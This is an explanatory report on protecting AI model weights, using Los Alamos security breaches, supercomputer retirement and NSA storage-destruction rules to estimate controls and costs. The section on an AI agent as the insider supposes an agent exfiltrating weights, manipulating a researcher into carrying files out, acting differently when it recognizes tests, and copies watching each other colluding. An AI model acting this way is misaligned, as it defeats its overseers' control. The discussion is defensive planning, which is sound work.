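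Nicolas Chaillan, who founded the AI platform Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that he estimated the market for secure government AI infrastructure at about $2 billion.

Retrieval can't help with documents that the user isn't allowed to read, so the laboratories turned to federated training. Carlson writes that they want to "share the model without sharing the data". This may work well for general skills, such as reading a laboratory's file formats, but the two aims conflict for specific facts, because the more the model helps someone who can't open the documents, the more of their contents it is likely to reveal.

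| Approach | How it limits access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches only what the user may read | Can't draw on other documents |
| Separate models | Gives each group a model trained on its own documents | Many models to train and maintain |
| One restricted model | Admits only people cleared for all the training data | Few users |
| Answer filter | Blocks known names and terms | Misses paraphrases and hints |

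Separate models for each group can take little extra storage. An operator can leave the main model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each group. If an adapter has 1% as many weights as a 70-billion-weight model, it takes up 1.4 GB. People who belong to several groups are harder to serve, because ten groups have 1,023 possible combinations and adapters trained separately may not work well together. An operator could provide adapters for the most common combinations and rely on retrieval for the rest.

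A private developer has a version of this problem even if it never handles government secrets. If it trains a coding assistant on its own research notes and unreleased code, every employee with access to the assistant could ask it about methods that only a few people are supposed to know. If the developer sold the same model, competitors could ask too. The developer should keep its most valuable notes out of the training data for any model it plans to release, and let its assistant look them up only for people allowed to read them.

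## How the isolation has failed

In the best-documented failures of the laboratories' isolation, people with permission to handle classified files copied them to less secure places. None of these failures involved a break-in from outside, and routine checks caught none of the known losses. Most of the public evidence comes from four cases at Los Alamos between 1999 and 2006, one of which turned out to be a bookkeeping error. The weaknesses in procedure are still relevant, though the equipment is now out of date.

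### The Wen Ho Lee tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved 19 large files from the laboratory's classified computers to its unclassified ones and then copied them to tape. *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001), the record of a US Senate hearing, describes the contents as programs that simulate a nuclear explosion, the exact dimensions of US weapons, and test data. The files were equivalent to 400,000 pages.

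There was no air gap to cross. One storage system served both the classified and the open computers, and software labels kept their files apart. Scientists often ran unclassified work on the faster classified machines, so the laboratory had given them a way to send the results back. Lee used it as follows:

1. He logged in to the classified side and chose the files.
2. He saved each one with the option `CL=U`, which told the system that the contents were unclassified.
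3. He sent the files to the open side through Machine C, a computer that existed to return unclassified work.
4. X Division scientists had no tape drives of their own, so he copied the files to tape on a colleague's computer in another division, using the colleague's password.

The transfers took Lee nearly 40 hours over 70 days. By 1997, the laboratory let users attach tape drives directly to classified computers, and he made his last tape without using the open side.

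The system logged each transfer under Lee's user number, but the files stayed on the open side for up to six years, where anyone with his password could reach them over the internet. The FBI had reasons to look earlier. Lee had lied to its agents in 1983 about contacting an espionage suspect, and in 1995 he signed two forms that let the government search his computer, but investigators didn't use them. They discovered the transfers in 1999 after finding a list of the files in his office during an inquiry into a suspected leak about a warhead. By then, Lee had deleted many of the files, and the laboratory's help desk had told him how to erase the backup copies, but staff recovered the contents from an archive.

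A grand jury indicted Lee in December 1999 on 59 counts. The FBI had no direct evidence that he had given anything to a foreign government, so prosecutors relied on circumstantial evidence of his intent, such as his efforts to hide the transfers. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of keeping a tape outside X Division without authorization. The government dropped the other 58, and Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail.

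Parker said that the length of the sentence was fair but that the government had "terribly wronged" Lee by holding him under harsh conditions before trial (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2000). He apologized for ordering the detention and said the executive branch had led him astray. He also did not understand why officials who had called Lee's release an extreme danger now agreed to it with almost no conditions.

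Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh replied at the U.S. Senate hearing two weeks later. They said a plea deal was the best way to learn what had happened to seven missing tapes, and that the judge's rulings would have exposed weapons secrets at a trial. The lead FBI agent had also had to correct his testimony. Reno and Freeh both denied that the government had targeted Lee for being ethnically Chinese.

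An AI developer could have similar trouble in court. To prove that stolen training methods were valuable, prosecutors might have to describe them in front of competitors. A developer therefore can't substitute the threat of prosecution for technical controls.

### Two hard drives and a wildfire

By June 2000, Los Alamos had restricted the transfer of large files from classified to unclassified systems, but this did not prevent someone from physically taking a drive.

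The next loss involved two hard drives from the toolkit of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which responds to nuclear threats. The drives held information for finding and dismantling nuclear devices, according to CBS News' *New Security Breaches At Los Alamos*. On the evening of 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached, two team members got permission to enter the X Division vault and move the kit somewhere safer. Browne (2000), the laboratory's director, testified that they apparently found the drives missing, replaced them with two backups and moved the kit. The team didn't report the loss to him for nearly three weeks.

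The laboratory had no reliable record of when the drives were last in the vault. Someone had confirmed they were there on 7 April but hadn't written it down, and someone else might have seen them on 27 April. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that 83 people had approval to enter the vault. Of these, 26 NEST workers had unrestricted access, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000).

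On 16 June the FBI found the drives behind a copying machine. Searchers had already gone through the room repeatedly, and an official told the *Los Angeles Times* that someone had probably been afraid to come forward and had dropped them there (*Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*). The Energy Secretary said there was no evidence of espionage. But Browne conceded that a NEST worker could have taken the drives home and copied them without anyone knowing, and recovering the originals could not show whether that had happened.

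Los Alamos then introduced bar codes and sign-out sheets for stored drives. The watchdog group POGO claims in *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos* that another drive disappeared under the new system. The laboratory said it had destroyed the drive, but POGO found no evidence of this. POGO relied partly on unnamed sources.

### A shutdown over disks that never existed

In July 2004, Los Alamos announced that it had lost track of two classified disks, its third such incident in eight months (Los Angeles Times' *Classified Disks Missing From Los Alamos Lab* (2004)). A week later, a laser accident partly blinded a student. On 16 July the director suspended all work except what he considered critical.

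In January 2005, DOE concluded that the disks reported missing from Los Alamos had never existed and that staff had only recorded bar codes for them, and the FBI agreed, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). DOE still cut the fee of the University of California, which ran the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported a cut of $5.1 million from an $8.7 million fee, while SpaceWar reported a cut of $5.8 million. DOE justified the penalty by citing the poor control of classified material that the investigation had revealed. Laboratory officials said that employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up the supposed loss.

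GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) gives the laboratory's estimate of the shutdown's cost, $121 million, and NNSA's upper limit, $370 million. GAO considered neither accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how employees actually spent their time. If a unit had daily labor costs of $10,000 and a tenth of its work was still suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last activity resumed. NNSA also included more of the management and support costs.

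Los Alamos restarted low-risk work first, and three-quarters of those activities had approval to resume by the end of July 2004. The last library of classified disks and drives reopened on 27 January 2005, 196 days after the director halted all work with them. Other DOE sites that used such media also had to stop work with them and count them, and reported spending $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore.

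Leaving Colossus 2 idle for 196 days would cost about $5.1 billion, at the $26 million a day estimated earlier. A developer should therefore plan smaller shutdowns in advance, so that it can freeze one storage system or one group's accounts while it investigates. It should also check early whether an item reported missing was ever there.

### Files in a contractor employee's home

During the shutdown, Los Alamos gathered its classified removable media into 20 libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. The lab cut its holdings from more than 80,000 pieces in late 2003 to 20,000 by March 2005, partly by moving the files to classified networks and destroying the disks.

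The libraries could count only the media that the laboratory knew about. According to Friedman, then DOE's Inspector General, police answering a call at a home in Los Alamos on 17 October 2006 found a flash drive with what appeared to be images of classified documents, along with several hundred marked pages. The home belonged to Jessica Quintana, a former employee of a subcontractor, who had been archiving records of underground nuclear tests. CBS News' *How Nuke Secrets Left Los Alamos* reports that she had received a top-secret clearance at 18 and walked out with the material in August.

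Published accounts differ on how much she took. CBS News mentions 400 pages, and eWeek's *Los Alamos Security Contractor Fumbles Nuclear Weapons Data* gives 1,500 pages and three flash drives. Laboratory security had noticed none of it in two months, and might never have noticed if the police had not come to the house for another reason.

### Taking away the disks and ports

One remedy for such thefts is to leave users nothing to copy files onto. A diskless workstation has a screen, keyboard, processor and memory, but no drive. It loads its operating system over the classified network at startup, keeps every file on a central server, and loses the contents of its memory when switched off. Staff can also remove or lock the USB ports, or set the operating system to accept only keyboards and mice. Anyone who needs a disk then has to ask a media library to make one.

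Each measure would have stopped some of the known losses but not others:

| Remedy | Lee's files, 1993–1997 | NEST drives, 2000 | Quintana's files, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person approves any change of label | Stops the move to the open side, but not the 1997 tape | No effect | No effect |
| No local drives or usable ports | Stops the 1997 tape | No effect, because the kit had to work away from the network | Stops the flash drive, but not the printed pages |
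| Staffed media library with daily counts | No effect on tapes it never issued | Shows the loss within a day | No effect on a private flash drive |
| Searches at the exit | Might find a tape | Might find a drive | Might find the pages or the flash drive |

There is little evidence that these measures worked. Los Alamos reduced the amount of media it had to guard, and its security officials expected a larger classified network to bring the total below 5,000. But the bar codes adopted in 2000 in a sense caused the false alarm of 2004, and the central libraries did not prevent the theft of 2006. GAO also reports that Los Alamos could not account for nine classified items during a move to another building. DOE concluded that staff had probably destroyed them before the move, so this too may have been a record-keeping failure.

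Storing files on a central server instead of 80,000 disks means staff have far fewer items to misplace, but it also concentrates the risk, because an administrator of that server can copy more at once than any user could carry. The laboratory would need to monitor its administrators at least as closely as it used to track the disks.

### Two cases from 2025

In July 2025, attackers got into NNSA's network through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, using a zero-day, a flaw that had no patch when the attacks began. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft blamed three Chinese groups, which it had seen exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July. *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (Cyber Daily, 2025) reports that a DOE spokesman confirmed the breach and said it began affecting the department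 on 18 July.

DOE said that the attack affected only a small number of systems (Israel National News). An unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised, which is weaker than an official finding that none was. Still, the statement is what one would expect if the affected servers were on an unclassified network, since the attackers came in over the internet.

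According to Quartz, the attack worked only on organizations that ran SharePoint on their own servers. DOE credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud version for limiting the damage. Hosting its own software does not necessarily make a developer safer, because without an air gap the developer has to do the patching and is still exposed to attackers.

The other case is closer to the Lee affair. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) concerns classified information that staff processed on unapproved systems at an NNSA laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The notice opened an investigation and did not establish a violation, but it suggests that classified data could still end up on unapproved systems 25 years after Lee's plea.

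### What the public record can't show

All the confirmed losses of classified material described above involved authorized people, and apart from a few printed documents, the material was on portable media. The pattern is real but exaggerated, because remote theft is less likely to become public. Staff can notice that a drive is missing from a vault, and a stolen document can be found in a house, but a remote thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. If the laboratory does notice, it has good reason to keep the theft secret, because an announcement would reveal to the attacker which methods it can detect.

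Chance also played a large part in how these losses were discovered. A wildfire led to the discovery that the drives were missing, an unrelated investigation led to Lee's tapes, and a police call led to Quintana's files. The one alarm that came from the laboratory's own records was false. If real losses are usually discovered by chance, others have probably gone unnoticed.

DOE has been slow to disclose even breaches of unclassified systems. Staff detected an attack on personnel data in mid-2005, but the people affected had still not heard about it a year later (DOE Office of Inspector General). Bodman (2006) apologized to 1,502 employees in *Statement by Secretary Bodman on Receiving DOE’s Inspector General’s Special Inquiry Report*. In 2007, a congressional committee learned of another Los Alamos incident from outside NNSA, although it had held two hearings on the laboratory's security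 that year (eWeek). DOE also withheld the full report on the Quintana case; the Energy Secretary said the law prohibited its release (Fox News, 2015).

The record therefore shows that insiders and portable media can defeat isolation, but not that air gaps stop hackers.

### When the asset is a weights file

Lee took hundreds of megabytes on ten tapes. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 2 TB, several thousand times as much, but still fits on one small drive. Copying it at 1 gigabyte a second would take 33 minutes. A thief could first round each weight to four bits, which often does little harm to a model's performance. That would shrink the file to 500 GB and cut the copying time to about eight minutes. The weights are too large to steal by reading them off a screen or hiding them in reports, but someone with a drive and a working port could still copy them.

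In other ways, weights are easier to protect than weapons data, because few people need to handle the file itself. A developer could let only a handful of people copy it, compared with the 83 who could enter the X Division vault. The speed cap suggested earlier for remote sessions would also suit most on-site workstations.

Keeping count of the copies would be harder. A training run that saved its 8 TB state every hour for 90 days would write 2,160 checkpoints, or about 17 petabytes, and the later ones would be nearly as valuable as the finished model. Los Alamos had trouble with its inventory partly because it had so many disks. A developer should delete old checkpoints automatically and record the location of each one it keeps. The software that writes a checkpoint should add it to the inventory only after confirming that the file exists, which would prevent an error like the one in 2004.

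Discovering a theft late would also do more harm with AI models than with weapons designs. Some weapons designs stay secret and useful for decades, so finding Lee's tapes after six years still mattered. A leading AI model may be out of date in a year or two. An investigation that began six years after the model was stolen could still lead to the thief's punishment, but the thief would already have had nearly all the benefit.

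### When an AI agent is the insider

An AI agent working inside the boundary could not physically carry a drive out, so locked ports and media libraries would work better against an agent acting alone than they did against Lee or Quintana. But the agent could still use the network's approved crossings or try to get a person to help. A researcher who trusted it might carry a file it had prepared across the boundary without knowing what the file contained.

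Lee transferred files to the open side entirely through typed commands, which an agent could issue as easily as a person. The transfers took him nearly 40 hours, but an agent could run the same commands in minutes, so a weekly log review would be too slow to stop it. The storage system should block any change to a file's label until a person outside the agent's team approves it through a separate login that the agent can't use.

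Deterrence would also be weaker. A clearance investigation covers years of a person's conduct, and people with clearances know they could go to prison. A new model has no such history, and nobody knows whether the threat of punishment would affect it. The developer could instead test the same model thousands of times with staged chances to steal, which no laboratory could do with an employee. But a model might recognize the tests and behave differently, and in 2026 some agents reached systems outside their tests.

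Copies of a model also share its faults. The 26 NEST workers had different motives, and most would presumably have reported a colleague they saw taking a hard drive. A thousand copies of one agent might all make the same bad decision, and a copy assigned to watch the others might make it too. So agents should not be the only reviewers of other agents' work, especially when they run on the same weights.

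The Lee case shows why each agent needs its own account. Lee made his tapes with a colleague's password, and investigators had to work out afterwards who had done what. If agents ran under their users' accounts, the log would not show whether a person or a program had copied a file. The logs and backups also need to be stored where neither the agent nor its user can erase them, and the help desk should call security if anyone asks to delete backups.

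## Retiring the machine and destroying its storage

A classified supercomputer still holds secrets after it shuts down, because its disks and flash memory keep their contents without power. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory faced this problem when it retired Sierra in 2025. It told users that Sierra and its unclassified counterparts, Lassen and RZAnsel, would stop at 8 a.m. on 30 September (press reports said October), and that their file systems would close on 3 November. Destroying the storage costs little compared with the price of such a machine. A large AI site would lose far more money if it could not resell its accelerators or return failed ones to the manufacturer.

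### Why laboratories retire working machines

Sequoia was still the 12th-fastest computer on the TOP500 list when Livermore shut it down on 31 January 2020, after eight years. HPCwire quotes the laboratory as explaining on Twitter that "we need the floor space for El Capitan." El Capitan was then due in 2022, but its first compute blades did not arrive until March 2024. Livermore gave up a useful machine four years before its replacement arrived, although it had to prepare the building in that time.

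Power use is another reason to replace a machine that still works. On the HPL benchmark, El Capitan does nearly five times as much arithmetic per megawatt as Sierra did. An AI developer short of electricity would have an even stronger reason to replace its old chips.

Old machines also become harder to maintain. Manufacturers stop making the parts, so each repair uses up a spare that staff may not be able to replace. Software suppliers end support, which leaves the machine without security patches. SlashGear gives parts, software support and the arrival of a successor as the reasons for retiring Sierra.

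Storage can wear out before the processors do. When Oak Ridge decided to run Summit, an unclassified machine with the same kinds of processor as Sierra, for an extra year, it first had to replace Summit's storage system, Alpine, because the drives were failing.

An analyst quoted in ITPro's *The long goodnight* says a modern supercomputer typically lasts five years. The weapons laboratories have often kept theirs longer. Sierra lasted about seven years and ASCI Red nine, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*.

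### From the first warning to the recycler

Livermore has a standard procedure for closing old file systems, set out in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC Lustre File System Retirement Schedule*. With the dismantling added, the full sequence is roughly:

1. The laboratory announces the dates, so users can change any programs that depend on the old storage.
2. For two weeks, users can read the old files but not change them. Staff kill any job that holds up the switch to read-only.
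3. For another four weeks, users can reach the files only from a few clusters meant for moving data. They copy what they want to keep.
4. Staff close the file system, remove the drives and destroy them.
5. They disconnect the power and cooling, then take the cabinets apart. Sierra had 240 racks on about 7,000 square feet of floor, and Livermore expected to spend the first few months of 2020 dismantling Sequoia's 96.
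6. Security staff approve the remains for release, and a recycler takes them.

Sierra's retirement differed slightly, because Livermore stopped the machine first and then gave users the month of October to copy their files through other clusters. Two smaller classified clusters, Tron and Vertex, used the same file system and lost access to it on the same day. Planners need to check which other machines use a file system before they set a date for retiring it.

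Users at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are responsible for saving their own data. During an earlier retirement on the classified side, the laboratory asked them to move critical files to the classified archive and leave the rest in place, without deleting anything. This saves time, but the archive keeps growing and must be protected long after the machine is gone. An AI developer that had not already deleted its old checkpoints would carry years of weights from one system to the next.

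### How each kind of memory keeps data

The most detailed current rules are in NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026). Several involve degaussing, which means exposing a device to a magnetic field strong enough to scramble the data. Disintegrating a device means cutting it into very small particles.

| Storage | How it keeps data | Treatments the NSA accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic disk | Magnetized grains on a spinning platter | Degauss, then bend the platters; disintegrate; or burn above 670°C |
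| Heat-assisted disk | Grains that resist change unless a laser heats them | Burn above 670°C |
| Magnetic tape | Magnetized grains on plastic film | Degauss; cut into particles of about 2 mm; or burn above 650°C |
| Flash memory | Electric charge trapped in tiny cells | Disintegrate in an approved machine, or burn above 500°C |
| Ordinary memory (DRAM and SRAM) | Charge or circuit states that need power | Remove all power, including batteries, for an hour |

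The NSA's lists of approved equipment may include other methods. The agency no longer has one method for all hard drives, because some contain flash memory as well as magnetic platters, and degaussing does not erase flash. These drives can look identical to purely magnetic ones, so staff have to check each drive's model number or destroy the whole drive by a method that works on both flash and platters.

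Heat-assisted disks are the hardest to dispose of. Their grains hold their magnetism so firmly at room temperature that the drive needs a laser to write on them, and degaussing isn't an approved treatment. The NSA warns that any hard drive made after 2020 may be of this type. Before buying the largest available disks, a developer should find out whether it will have access to a suitable incinerator and how it would guard the drives on the way there.

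The NSA does not list overwriting as a disposal method. A drive can stop using a damaged area without erasing it, and later commands may not reach it. Flash drives also have spare cells that the computer can't address directly, and they move data around to even out wear.

The NSA relies on its equipment list to set the particle size for shredded flash memory. SEM, which sells shredders, gives the size as 2 mm for classified solid-state drives. The particles must be small because flash stores data so densely. If a chip of 100 square millimeters holds 125 GB, a fragment measuring 2 mm on each side could hold 5 GB. Reading such a fragment would be extremely difficult, but a coarse shredder could leave whole chips intact.

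### Which rules apply to a weapons laboratory

The NSA's manual binds the NSA and its own contractors. Under it, other government contractors must follow the agency that oversees them. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), goes further and allows classified information to be destroyed only with equipment on the NSA's lists.

The Department of Energy (DOE) used to have its own tables of approved treatments for storage media, in its *Media Sanitization Manual* (2008). Staff could overwrite a classified disk three times and reuse it in an unclassified system inside DOE, but they could not sell it or give it away. If any area of the disk could not be overwritten, they had to destroy it. A second person had to check at least 5% of the erased media.

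The Department of Energy (2011) canceled that manual but noted that cancellation alone did not release contractors from it if their contracts already included it. The laboratories now work under the general security orders of DOE and NNSA. A planner can reasonably start from the NSA's figures but needs the local security office to confirm them.

### Whether a processor or circuit board can leave

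The NSA's rules in principle allow a processor to be released. Its caches are SRAM, and the fast memory beside an AI accelerator is DRAM, so both lose their contents without power. The NSA advises holding down the power button after unplugging the equipment, to drain any charge that could preserve data in memory.

A circuit board is harder to release because it usually has flash chips for firmware, and some boards store settings or error records. The NSA tells staff who can't identify a device's memory to ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the volatile memory in a product. They must then destroy any permanent memory on the board. An official then has to accept the remaining risk and declare the remains unclassified.

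The laboratories have not always handled retired hardware the same way. Sandia National Laboratories' *Media Sanitization* (2012) lists whole circuit boards, server blades and supercomputers among the equipment Sandia sent out for refurbishment or recovery of materials. The slides don't say whether any of those supercomputers had done classified work. SlashGear describes the destruction of Sierra's boards and processors as well as its flash memory. Livermore may have found it easier to destroy the seven-year-old boards than to prove that none of their chips still held classified data.

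Owners have more options for disposing of unclassified machines. *Pssst… Wanna Buy An Old Supercomputer?* (List, 2024) reported that the US government was auctioning Cheyenne, a retired supercomputer in Wyoming.

### Shredding Alpine's drives

Alpine is a good example of the labor involved, even though it held only unclassified data. It had 250 petabytes of storage on 32,494 hard drives in 40 cabinets, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Workers removed every drive by hand, put it in a locked bin and took it to a secure location. There, a technician from a local company fed the drives into a mobile shredder, which cut each one into strips a few inches long in about ten seconds. The scrap went to the laboratory's metal recycling program, which returns the proceeds to the laboratory's budget.

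The shredding time for Alpine alone works out as follows:

- 32,494 × 10 = 324,940 seconds
- 324,940 ÷ 3,600 = about 90 hours

The team also shredded about 10,000 drives from other systems, bringing the total shredding time to 118 hours. The whole job took just under two months. Assuming 40 eight-hour working days, the shredder ran for a little more than a third of that time. Removing the drives and moving them probably took much of the rest.

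In 2019, Oak Ridge's own staff took nine months to dispose of about 20,000 drives from an earlier system called Atlas. With the outside company, the laboratory disposed of twice as many in less than a quarter of the time and at a lower cost. It then argued for buying its own shredder.

If Alpine's data had been classified, shredding alone would not have been enough, because the strips were too large, unless the shredder was on the NSA's list for that purpose. Workers could have used the same shredder if they had degaussed each drive first, because the NSA accepts any hard drive shredder after degaussing. They would also have had to test the degausser before each session.

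Classified handling would also require more records and staff. If two cleared workers spent three minutes on each of Alpine's drives, checking its serial number, degaussing it and signing for it, the work would take 3,250 person-hours and cost $325,000 at $100 an hour. One pair would need about 200 working days, so the laboratory would want several pairs. The shredding company's technicians would need clearances or escorts, and someone would have to check their shredder for fragments before it left.

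### What an AI developer would give up

A private developer's weights are not classified, so it could choose less strict rules. The estimate below assumes that it copies the strictest practice, and destroys every accelerator and flash drive that has been inside the isolated site. It uses a site the size of Colossus 2, with 440,000 accelerators. The prices and rates are assumptions, not market data:

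- Each accelerator costs $40,000 and would resell for 10% of that after five years.
- Each server has eight accelerators and ten flash drives, so the site has 550,000 drives. A drive costs $500 and would resell for 20% of that.
- Each year, 3% of the accelerators and 1% of the drives fail. The manufacturer would replace them free for three years, but only if it gets the failed parts back.
- Two workers spend three minutes on each drive, at $100 an hour each.

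| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator resale | 440,000 × $40,000 × 10% | $1.76 billion |
| Accelerator warranty | 440,000 × $40,000 × 3% × 3 years | $1.58 billion |
| Flash resale | 550,000 × $500 × 20% | $55 million |
| Flash warranty | 550,000 × $500 × 1% × 3 years | $8 million |
| Labor to destroy the flash | 55,000 person-hours × $100 | $5.5 million |
| Total | | About $3.4 billion |

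The total is about 7% of the site's estimated $47 billion cost. It depends most on when the developer sells. If the developer replaced the accelerators after three years, when they might still sell for 30% of their original price, the total would rise to about $6.9 billion, or 15%.

The warranty figure is probably too high. The manufacturer would have to supply a new accelerator whether or not it got the failed one back, so without the return it loses only the chance to repair the old one and learn why it failed. It might accept a fee instead, as some manufacturers already do for failed drives. If the fee were 20% of the price and the accelerators resold for only 5%, the total would fall to about $1.3 billion, or less than 3% of the site's cost.

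Accelerators account for 98% of the $3.4 billion, but staff would expect to find copies of the weights on the flash drives. A developer could therefore avoid most of the loss by destroying all the flash drives and releasing the accelerators after an hour without power. It would still have to deal with the permanent memory on each accelerator board, preferably by choosing boards that hold this memory on a removable part. It could also keep old accelerators inside the isolated site for smaller experiments, as long as they were worth the electricity.

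Destroying this much flash would still require planning. At ten seconds a drive, one shredder would need 191 eight-hour days to destroy 550,000 drives, and a machine that cuts flash into 2 mm particles might well be slower. Running several machines at once could shorten the job.

Drives that fail early need the most care, because a drive that fails in its first year could hold weights from the current run. Most of the weights on a five-year-old drive would be out of date and of little value, though training methods and private data might stay useful for longer. Technicians replace failed drives one at a time during ordinary repairs, when a missing drive is easier to overlook than during a planned shutdown. The developer should record each failed drive as soon as a technician removes it, and destroy it within days.
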